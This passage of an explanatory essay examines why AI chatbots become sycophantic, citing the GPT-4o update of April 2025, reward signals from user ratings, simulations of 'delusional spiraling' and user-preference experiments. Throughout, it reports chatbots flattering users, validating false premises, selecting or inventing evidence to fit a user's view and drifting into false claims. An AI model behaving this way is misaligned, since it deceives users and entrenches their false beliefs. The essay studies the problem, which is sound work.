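The best-documented case in a major product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal probably increased the sycophancy further because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

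The earlier arithmetic can show how this might work, again with invented numbers. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the correction scores 0.30 higher on a signal for correctness, while the agreeing answer scores 0.20 higher on user approval. The correction is ahead by 0.10 overall, so training reduces agreement from 20% to about 8%. If the company doubles the weight on approval, the agreeing answer is ahead by 0.10 and agreement rises to about 40%, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

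*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that before the release, OpenAI made many candidate versions and tested a handful on some of its users. Four employees said people preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

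OpenAI agrees that some expert testers had doubts and that it released the update because users had responded well. It adds that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. That seems to conflict with the account of three employees, who told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, though the discussion may have taken place outside the formal tests. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, even though its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

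Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" was told the idea had potential. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the original prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and that OpenAI had since revised it. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and a model can match someone's tone without endorsing their beliefs. But if changing the prompt did reduce the sycophancy within hours, training alone didn't determine how the product behaved.

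Memory was another product choice. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found one under artificial conditions. They placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before messages designed to make a model agree inappropriately with that user. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A stored note that the man distrusts official sources might therefore affect the answer to his next question about aircraft, though real memories are patchier than these profiles.

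The new thumbs-based reward is probably not the only cause, because the version that OpenAI restored had problems too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Earlier training on users' preferences may help explain this. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report quoted on a personal website, says that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. People liked the answers from pre-release versions that relied heavily on these choices more, but those versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

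Neither OpenAI nor the Times measured how the update handled conspiracy theories, but OpenAI says the update validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger. Judging by its behaviour on other subjects, the man would probably have got a more agreeable answer about chemtrails that weekend than a month or two earlier.

### Approval and return visits

OpenAI has documented that it trained a model on approval of individual answers. This is narrower than the common accusation that companies train chatbots to keep users talking.

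The goals of winning users' approval and increasing the time they spend can conflict. The chatbot that learned to end conversations to get "Love" reactions was gaining approval in a way that would presumably reduce time spent. A chatbot could also hold people's attention with cliffhangers and follow-up questions that annoy them. Validation might serve both goals, but evidence that it serves one isn't necessarily evidence that it serves the other.

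Return visits may still have influenced which version of GPT-4o people received. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at when it tries a model on a small group of users. Choosing HH partly because people came back to it would count as engagement-optimised training, but it would not mean that return visits were a reward during training, which no one has publicly reported. It is also unclear whether return visits decided the choice, since people also preferred HH's answers and OpenAI might have chosen it for that reason alone.

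Other companies are more open about optimising for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how a large company refined its model over 15 versions to increase social engagement in a product that millions of people use. The paper doesn't establish that the model became more sycophantic, and a character built for social chat may rarely discuss whether a conspiracy theory is true.

*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash, adjusts the chatbot's system prompt and judges the results mainly by how many people return the next day. One reason is that software logs return visits automatically, whereas many users find clinical questionnaires a burden and abandon them. But each new prompt must first pass tests for safety and sycophancy. The developers evidently thought that optimising for return visits might otherwise produce sycophancy. If these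 tests work, a company can pursue return visits without making its chatbot more sycophantic.

### Whose thumbs?

One reply to the design view is that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users, and OpenAI only relied on them too heavily. The invented table partly supports this reply, because the same heavy optimisation would have made the chatbot agree less if people had slightly preferred corrections.

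The reaction to HH's release makes it harder to say what users wanted, though. People in the trial liked HH, yet within days OpenAI's most vocal users were complaining about it. Perhaps the two groups were different kinds of people, or perhaps flattery is pleasant at first but becomes tiresome over many answers. If the second explanation is right, a thumbs-up on a single answer was a poor measure of what even the person who gave it wanted, and OpenAI chose to train on it. Users also gave those ratings while using ChatGPT for everything from recipes to code, and very few of the ratings can have concerned conspiracy theories. So if the model became more likely to validate belief in chemtrails, a tendency that users had rewarded on other topics probably carried over.

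Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how much agreement a model learns from automated judges, with no ratings from users. They asked Claude to write grading criteria for 20 admirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria, and again with criteria that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original values and 36.9% with their opposites, and it was higher with the original value in all 20 pairs.

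This experiment shows that design can produce agreement without user preference, but the effect was small. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9% even with a neutral judge, so most of it was not due to the values. The values tested had also been chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, whereas some randomly chosen values raised the rate and others lowered it.

OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence of how much control a company has. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that the new model was colder, so OpenAI was evidently able to make its chatbot less agreeable than they wanted.

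## The view that leading questions and ordinary model behaviour are enough

A chatbot might strengthen a conspiracy belief even if its user doesn't want confirmation and its maker never aimed for users' approval. Someone who half believes in chemtrails may want to know what is going on. He suspects the government is spraying something, so he asks why it won't admit what it is spraying, and the model answers the question as he put it. He takes the answer for a fair sample of the evidence, becomes a little surer, and asks a more slanted question next time.

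This view is a full explanation only if people slant their questions without meaning to and models follow the slant for reasons other than approval. Good evidence supports the claim about people, although most of it concerns subjects such as caffeine and student debt. The claim about models is harder to establish because the chatbots people use have already gone through preference training.

### Slanted questions

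Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how people's beliefs affect what they search for. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then wrote a search term to learn more. The healthier they already thought it was, the more their search term leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had chosen the term to confirm what they believed, and the correlation barely fell when the researchers left those people out. On six preset topics, including nuclear energy and bitcoin, the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24, and most search terms didn't lean either way.

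So a slanted question is poor evidence that the person asking wants a slanted answer. However, the 8% figure relies on people's own accounts of their motives, and people who want to be told they are right may not notice or admit it.

The slant matters because it changes what people read. Leung and Urminsky randomly gave 774 people a ChatGPT answer to one of two opposed queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". People's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. People also didn't seem to notice the problem, and a second search of their own didn't weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking people in advance to imagine the results of the opposite search reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

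The effect of search terms is easy to overstate. In another of the studies, 751 people looked up the health effects of caffeine, some with their own search term and some with a balanced one, and both groups mostly kept their prior beliefs. On average, each extra point of prior belief was associated with 0.64 points of later belief among people who used their own term and 0.55 among those who used a balanced one.

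People may ask more one-sided questions of a chatbot than of a search box. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two online experiments using GPT-4, with a total of 263 people in the United States. In the first, people researched a disputed policy, such as forgiving student debt, before writing a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search box and others a chatbot, and both drew on the same balanced set of documents. On average, the share of a person's queries that fitted their existing opinion exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with the search box and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot.

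People may write longer and more expressive messages to a chatbot, and may treat the exchange as a social one in which it is normal to air opinions. One participant complained about greedy colleges and asked whether it wouldn't be better to treat that greed as the issue. The question is leading, but the participant seems to be thinking aloud more than looking for approval.

The slanted queries had surprisingly little effect. People who used the neutral chatbot didn't report more extreme attitudes afterwards, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of people who had used the search box. But they favoured a new article that supported their side over one that opposed it by a wider margin, so the conversation may have affected how they received later information.

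In the second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao made some of the chatbots express an opinion by changing their documents and instructions. When the chatbot agreed with the user, the lean in people's queries rose to 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral version. Their attitudes also moved about a quarter of a point further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point scale, though this shift was of borderline statistical significance. Yet they rated the agreeing chatbot as hardly more biased than other participants rated the neutral one. A chatbot that disagreed with users barely reduced the lean in their queries.

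The two experiments together suggest that a leading question has little effect unless the model responds to its slant. A chatbot that agrees then gets more leading questions, and the user doesn't notice anything wrong. But the experiments covered policy disputes with a reasonable case on both sides, whereas a search about chemtrails should turn up far more rebuttals than support.

Research on ordinary web searches about false claims has had mixed results. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that looking up a false or misleading news story made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate it as true. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports the opposite result for hostile misinformation in Japan about Koreans. Searching reduced false belief on average, and the largest drop was among people who were inclined to believe the claim and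 were told to look for confirmation. If a slanted search were enough to entrench a false belief, those people should have become surer of it.

A search engine shows several sources, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) found in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that people judge information more credible when it comes in conversational form. The man may therefore trust a chatbot's answer more than the same sentences on a web page.

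### Five true facts

Even someone who reasons well can be badly misled by mistaking a selective answer for a fair one. In an invented example, a man is 60% confident that chemtrails are real. The chatbot tells him five true things, such as that aircraft can seed clouds and that scientists have proposed spraying particles to cool the planet. He thinks he would be 1.5 times as likely to hear each one if the theory were true as if it were false. To update his confidence, he multiplies his odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, for each fact.

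His starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Each of the five facts multiplies them by 1.5, which brings them to about 11.4 to 1. His confidence rises from 60% to 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and then 92%.

The man's arithmetic is correct, but he is mistaken about where the facts came from. If the chatbot picked them to suit his question, and could have found five such facts whether or not anybody was spraying, each likelihood ratio should have been 1 and he should have stayed at 60%. The answer as a whole still validates the theory, even though every fact in it is true.

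### Simulated users who reason perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built this mistake into a model of a whole conversation. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her confidence by exactly the amount that the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She has no wish to be right. She starts undecided about a claim with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of the conversation goes like this:

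1. She voices an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The bot reports one item. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever would most support the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
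4. She updates her confidence, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The bot is sycophantic in a proportion π of the rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the example of the five facts, so an undecided user reaches 99% confidence once the items for the false answer outnumber those against it by twelve.

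With an impartial bot this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often at a π of just 0.1, and in half of all conversations at a π of 1. In that extreme case the evidence has no connection with the truth, and the user becomes sure of whichever answer she happened to lean towards early on.

Made-up evidence alone didn't explain the result. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented things at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot did at the same rate, because its inventions didn't build on what the user had just said.

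A bot that could only state truths misled fewer users, but its sycophancy still raised the rate of false certainty, again from a π of 0.1 upwards. The reason can be worked out from the model's settings. Suppose the bot always selects the true item that best suits the user. When she states the false answer, at least one of the bot's two items supports her 64% of the time, whereas an impartial bot would report such an item only 40% of the time. When she states the true answer, the bot has to report an item against it only 16% of the time. On balance, these selected truths move her towards the right answer if she is less than about 71% confident in the wrong one, and further towards the wrong one if she is more confident than that.

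Next, the researchers simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its answers and tries to estimate π from them. She was much harder to mislead, but sycophancy still raised the rate of false certainty when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values the rate fell, because the bot agreed so often that she recognised the sycophancy. This fits the earlier point that a chatbot's agreement isn't evidence if it agrees with everybody.

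Sycophancy again misled the informed user when the bot stated only truths, and the effect was significant from a π of 0.2. The truthful bot misled her even more effectively than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true statements leaves fewer statistical traces. If so, a sceptical user might recognise an invented government memo about chemtrails but still be misled by a series of accurate remarks about cloud seeding.

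Real conversations differ from this simulation in several ways. The simulated user learns about the world only from the bot, whereas the man can ask a friend or read a newspaper. He also may not start at 50%, and a user who starts closer to the truth goes wrong less often in the model. But he can't keep an exact tally of how often the chatbot has agreed with him. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and still sank deeper into false beliefs.

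The rate of sycophancy is uncertain too. The rough estimate used for leading models, 50% to 70%, comes from tests with medical and mathematical questions. In Heterodox Academy's informal tests with conspiratorial claims, the rate was 3% to 20%. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, since neither measures how a chatbot selects evidence. If the lower figures are more accurate for conspiracy theories, the model predicts a smaller effect, though not necessarily a negligible one.

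### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, arrive at a similar result by treating sycophancy as a problem of sampling. Their user is trying to work out some pattern in the world. He tells the chatbot his current hypothesis, h*, and the chatbot replies with an example, d. An unbiased chatbot draws its example from the real world, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the user were right:

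unbiased: d ~ p(d | truth)

sycophantic: d ~ p(d | h*)

The user can't tell whether the chatbot is unbiased or sycophantic, so he assumes it is unbiased and applies Bayes' rule, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h). With an unbiased chatbot, his confidence gradually settles on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. With a sycophantic one, Batista and Griffiths prove that the average of p(h | d) equals p(h), the confidence he had before. This is because he puts forward each hypothesis in proportion to how likely he thinks it is, so the examples come up exactly as often as he already expected.

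But average confidence can stay the same while each person's confidence changes. Suppose 100 people are each 60% confident in the chemtrail theory. About 60 of them suggest the theory to a chatbot, about 40 suggest the ordinary explanation, and each person gets examples that fit what they suggested. After enough examples, the first group is nearly certain that the government is spraying them, and the second is nearly certain that it isn't. Average confidence is still 60%, though nobody has learned anything about whether the theory is true.

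Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them another sequence meant to help, and they repeated this until they had made three guesses. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences. The table gives the average change in confidence between the first guess and the third.

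| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instruction on the matter | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. With either, few people found the rule and most ended up more confident. The advantage of random sequences over the default is too large to put down to chance, though more people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which makes its figures a little less reliable. The difference in discovery between contradicting and confirming guesses could be due to chance.

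This is the best evidence that a chatbot can make users more confident in a wrong idea they have no stake in, since hardly anyone had a reason to want the rule to be "add two". In another group, the chatbot was told to make participants feel intelligent and correct, but not which sequences to pick. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that praise did more harm than the default behaviour, and the choice of examples seems to matter more.

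Batista and Griffiths point out that their task was abstract and had low stakes. They don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger with deep-seated beliefs. Conspiracy theories also differ from the puzzle because the chatbot's training data includes rebuttals. In the puzzle, all the chatbot's examples fit the real rule, and it never had to leave out a known refutation to please the user.

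### Why a model might go along

GPT-5.1 had been through preference training, so the experiment can't show whether its default behaviour came from learning what people approve of. Batista and Griffiths list that as one of several possibilities. A model might treat a stated guess as a request to check it, and so look for examples that fit. It might also stay consistent with what the user has said because it learned from human writing, where each sentence usually agrees with the last. A question that assumes secret spraying probably appears most often in texts that go on assuming it.

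Older models went along with false premises that they had the knowledge to reject. *When Helpfulness Backfires* describes tests in which researchers asked for misleading medical advice that made sense only if a drug's brand name and generic name referred to different drugs. The models could match the names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt included a line allowing them to refuse, both rejected more than 60% of the requests. The models seem to have been following instructions more than agreeing with the user.

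Testing models before preference training separates these causes more cleanly. In the Anthropic research on raters described earlier, some sycophancy was already present before the reinforcement learning stage, which supports the view that approval isn't the only source. The company may still have contributed to it, because developers usually also train a model on example conversations before that stage, and they choose what kind of assistant the examples portray.

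Repeating a false statement in a long conversation can also lead a model to accept it. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona gave seven models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them up to 50 times in the same conversation. According to Financial Express, which covered their 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements but accepted 18 by the end, a change the researchers call conversational drift. In 34 of the 100 sequences, the model also alternated between rejecting and accepting the same statement.

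All seven models are now old, and the problem was mostly confined to the weakest of them. GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3% of exchanges, GPT-4o in less than 1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. Digital Trends reports one exception, DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1% under plain repetition to 22.2% when the researchers argued with it, though its sarcasm made some answers hard to classify. Models also affirmed false statements more often on obscure subjects. A user who keeps pressing an obscure theory about his own town may therefore be more likely to get a model to agree than one who keeps pressing a theory about chemtrails.

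Drift does seem to happen without any aim to please. When shown their own mistakes in a new conversation, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models corrected every one. They had the right answer available, but the earlier conversation had kept them from giving it. However, the large differences between models count against the idea that drift is simply ordinary behaviour for a language model. If it were, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have shown more of it.

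Newer models do well at rejecting famous falsehoods, at least in tests that use set questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths under default settings, even when the user seemed to be a convinced believer. The main difference was that believers got answers that were harder to read. Vaccine myths overlap with conspiracy theories and, like chemtrails, have many published rebuttals. On such subjects, a leading question evidently isn't enough to produce validation.

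### The bot in the simulations

Both Bayesian papers assume an unbiased user and a sycophantic chatbot. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, a perfectly rational user who talks to an impartial bot almost never ends up badly wrong. Their results weaken the view that a chatbot can mislead only users who want confirmation. They don't absolve the company, because something must cause the bot's selective use of evidence. Chandra and colleagues attribute it to preference training, which can amplify a slight bias among raters.

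It is also doubtful that "ordinary model behaviour" is an alternative to design, since a company can make a design choice without intending to please users. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some used a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant answer, and others used one instructed to cover several perspectives. The broader answers shifted people's beliefs, and people found them just as useful and relevant. On that subject, at least, a company could stop its chatbot from following the slant of a question without making its answers seem less useful.

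The same instruction would work poorly for chemtrails, because the chatbot would present the conspiracy theory and the evidence against it as equally credible. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some people to more misinformation, and give Barack Obama's birthplace as an example. The man needs a chatbot that questions the premise and tells him there is no spraying to admit. Judging by the vaccine tests, companies can already build models that do this for well-known myths.

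## Do people choose chatbots that agree with them?

According to the demand-side view, most users won't put up with a chatbot that questions their false premises, because people prefer one that takes their side. Researchers have tested this on several thousand people, but none of the experiments below used conspiracy theories. Participants talked about quarrels, personal decisions, policy and political news, so applying the results to a conspiracy theory such as chemtrails takes some care.

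### Ratings of agreement and criticism

The largest test is a Stanford-led study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other tended to disapprove. The table gives the estimated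 advantage of the agreeing version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Quality of answers | Trust in its ability | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

Agreeable answers are often warm too, so the first experiment varied tone separately from content to check whether people might be rewarding friendliness. Some replies were informal and emotional, others neutral and machine-like, and each kind came in an agreeing and a critical version. Tone alone had no reliable effect on any rating. It only changed how much agreement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity, which was less when the reply was warm. The content of the answers therefore seems to explain the difference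 more than their friendliness does.

The second experiment varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Participants rated the same reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but in both cases they gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them.

The comparison doesn't include neutral replies, which Cheng and colleagues found people often took as approval. Without them, it is hard to tell whether people enjoyed hearing that they were right or just disliked hearing that they were wrong. A company would have reason to avoid criticism in either case, but it would have reason to add agreement only if people enjoyed hearing that they were right.

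The agreeing replies also changed people's minds. After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did. People who have just been convinced they behaved well will naturally think well of an answer that told them so. They might then have rated the agreeing replies highly more because the replies persuaded them than because they like agreement.

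### A choice of three chatbots

Average ratings don't show how many people would pick the agreeing chatbot if they could compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment that tested this. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one raised counterarguments. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. Participants then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

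The affirming chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third if the three chatbots had split them evenly. The published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, but not which got more. Neither the topic nor the order made a detectable difference.

This is good evidence that people generally want chatbots to agree with them, as the demand-side view requires. More than twice as many people chose the affirming chatbot as chose any other, and one of the alternatives was neutral, so people weren't merely avoiding criticism. But 45% chose something else after trying the affirming chatbot, which is too many to dismiss as a few unusual users who like to argue.

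People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say they did so because it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

The neutral chatbot may have been at a slight disadvantage. The researchers put its answers through a second pass to remove any validating language, which could easily have made them sound stiff.

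### More agreement than the default

If people simply wanted agreement, a chatbot that agreed more than today's products should please them more. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default model and three with system prompts that made them objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The strongly sycophantic version had instructions never to tell users they were wrong.

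They first measured how the versions behaved. In one test, they gave the model requests for advice and statements of opinion, and recorded how often it accepted the user's assumptions without questioning them. In another, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods. Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policies: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The last two columns of the table show how their ratings differed from those for the objective version, on five-point scales.

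| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general knowledge questions asked without pressure, so the prompts had changed how much the model deferred to users but not its general knowledge.

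People rated the objective version clearly lower than the rest on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default on trust. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people also liked a default chatbot about as much as a validating one.

This finding has limitations. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Ratings were also near the top of the scale (the strongly sycophantic version averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect), which left little room for higher scores. And the policy questions had no correct answer, so participants never saw how easily the strongly sycophantic version abandoned correct answers. Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and that no participant knowingly chose a false answer over a true one.

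People may also have been reacting to a curt tone, because the objective version's prompt told it to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic prompts asked for warmth. They might have disliked being made to doubt, too. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version but only 3.6% of those with the default. But they didn't cut discussions with the objective version short, since the number of exchanges was about the same with every version.

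Taken at face value, the result suggests that users' approval rises as a chatbot goes from blunt to agreeable, then levels off. That would help explain why companies don't sell anything like the objective version, but it would give them little reason to make the default more agreeable. Users' preferences may still have shaped the default, because the ratings would look the same if preference training had already made the model so agreeable that further agreement no longer raised approval.

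### Choosing a partisan fact-checker

The choice between chatbots may matter more when people know something about them in advance. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 Americans two chatbots for checking political headlines. A menu listed examples of the news outlets each would consult, including The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. The researchers had also instructed the first to answer from a left-leaning perspective and the second from a right-leaning one. Participants used the chatbot they picked to check eight headlines, half of them false.

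Most people picked their own side's chatbot, but liberals did so far more consistently than conservatives.

| Political group | Chose the left-leaning chatbot | Chose the right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Both chatbots were fairly accurate. Across this experiment and a companion one, in which 412 people used both chatbots, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones. The right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 85–91% of false headlines and 80–86% of true ones.

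These choices could come from trust in the news outlets, even though they look like a wish for confirmation. Participants hadn't seen either chatbot's answers and knew only which outlets each one consulted. A liberal who thinks The Guardian is more reliable than Breitbart would choose the left-leaning chatbot even if he only wanted accuracy. Williams concedes the same about partisan news. Trust would also explain why more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot.

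People's responses to corrections suggest that they chose a congenial chatbot more because they trusted it than because they wanted it to agree with them. When the chosen chatbot correctly labelled a headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.78 in the companion experiment, where people couldn't choose. So people who had picked a congenial chatbot still let it correct them. However, some of those false headlines suited the other side, and people were presumably glad to stop believing them.

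The corrections also depended on a design choice. The researchers had instructed both chatbots to consult fact-checking organisations where possible, whatever their politics. Without that instruction, the same users might have picked the same chatbots and got worse answers. When a chatbot mistakenly called a true headline false, people believed that too, and their trust in the headline fell by about a point.

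If a man who half believes in chemtrails prefers a chatbot that draws on the websites he reads, this experiment suggests that he might accept a correction from it. The experiment can't show that he would, because belief in a political headline rarely matters to anyone as much as belief in a conspiracy theory can.

### What people say they want

People's stated preferences suggest otherwise. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people describing what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. A separate group of 228 people told the researchers who ran the three-chatbot experiment that care and validation mattered much more to them from somebody close than from a chatbot. They valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either source.

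Yet an affirming chatbot mainly provides care and validation. In another of that team's experiments, 391 people talked to either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. They rated the affirming one higher on emotional support, validation and making them feel certain, but no higher on practical advice. So most people chose a chatbot that did better on things they had said they wanted less from AI.

One explanation is that people sincerely want the truth but choose a more pleasant answer when one is available. Another is that their choices are consistent with wanting the truth. Suppose a man is 70% sure that the government is spraying chemicals. By his own estimate, an answer that confirms the spraying has a 70% chance of being right, and a denial has a 30% chance. If he cares only about accuracy, he should rate the confirming answer higher, just as he would if he wanted confirmation.

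Some evidence supports this second explanation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had talked to agreeing models frequently described them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The explanation fits the choice between three chatbots less well, because the people who chose the affirming one stressed that it understood them. But they were discussing personal situations, where there is often no fact to get right. People are more likely to mistake agreement for accuracy when they are discussing a factual claim about aircraft.

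The two explanations give a company that trains on ratings the same incentive, since it sees only the rating, but they differ on what would satisfy users. People who want to be told they are right will dislike any correction, while those who want the truth may be happy with a convincing one. The raters studied by Sharma and colleagues behaved more like the second group, usually favouring a well-explained correction, although the misconceptions weren't their own.

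### Agreement that users don't notice

People can't deliberately choose agreement if they don't recognise it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little machine learning experience tried to repair two faulty prediction models, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when a student had made no mistake.

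Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and about 5% with the agreeing one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from none. Yet there was no clear difference in how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they found the two chatbots. Asked afterwards whether the chatbots differed, half said they had noticed nothing, five more mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting, and only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Several students attributed the difference to themselves, including one who had done worse with the agreeing chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions.

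If these students are typical, users' ratings wouldn't have given a company a reason to choose one chatbot over the other, even though one was nearly useless. Ratings can therefore fail to discourage agreement even when nobody wants it. A company could have found the problem by checking whether the students fixed their models. There is no such check for a conversation about chemtrails, because the man comes away with nothing that would visibly fail to work.

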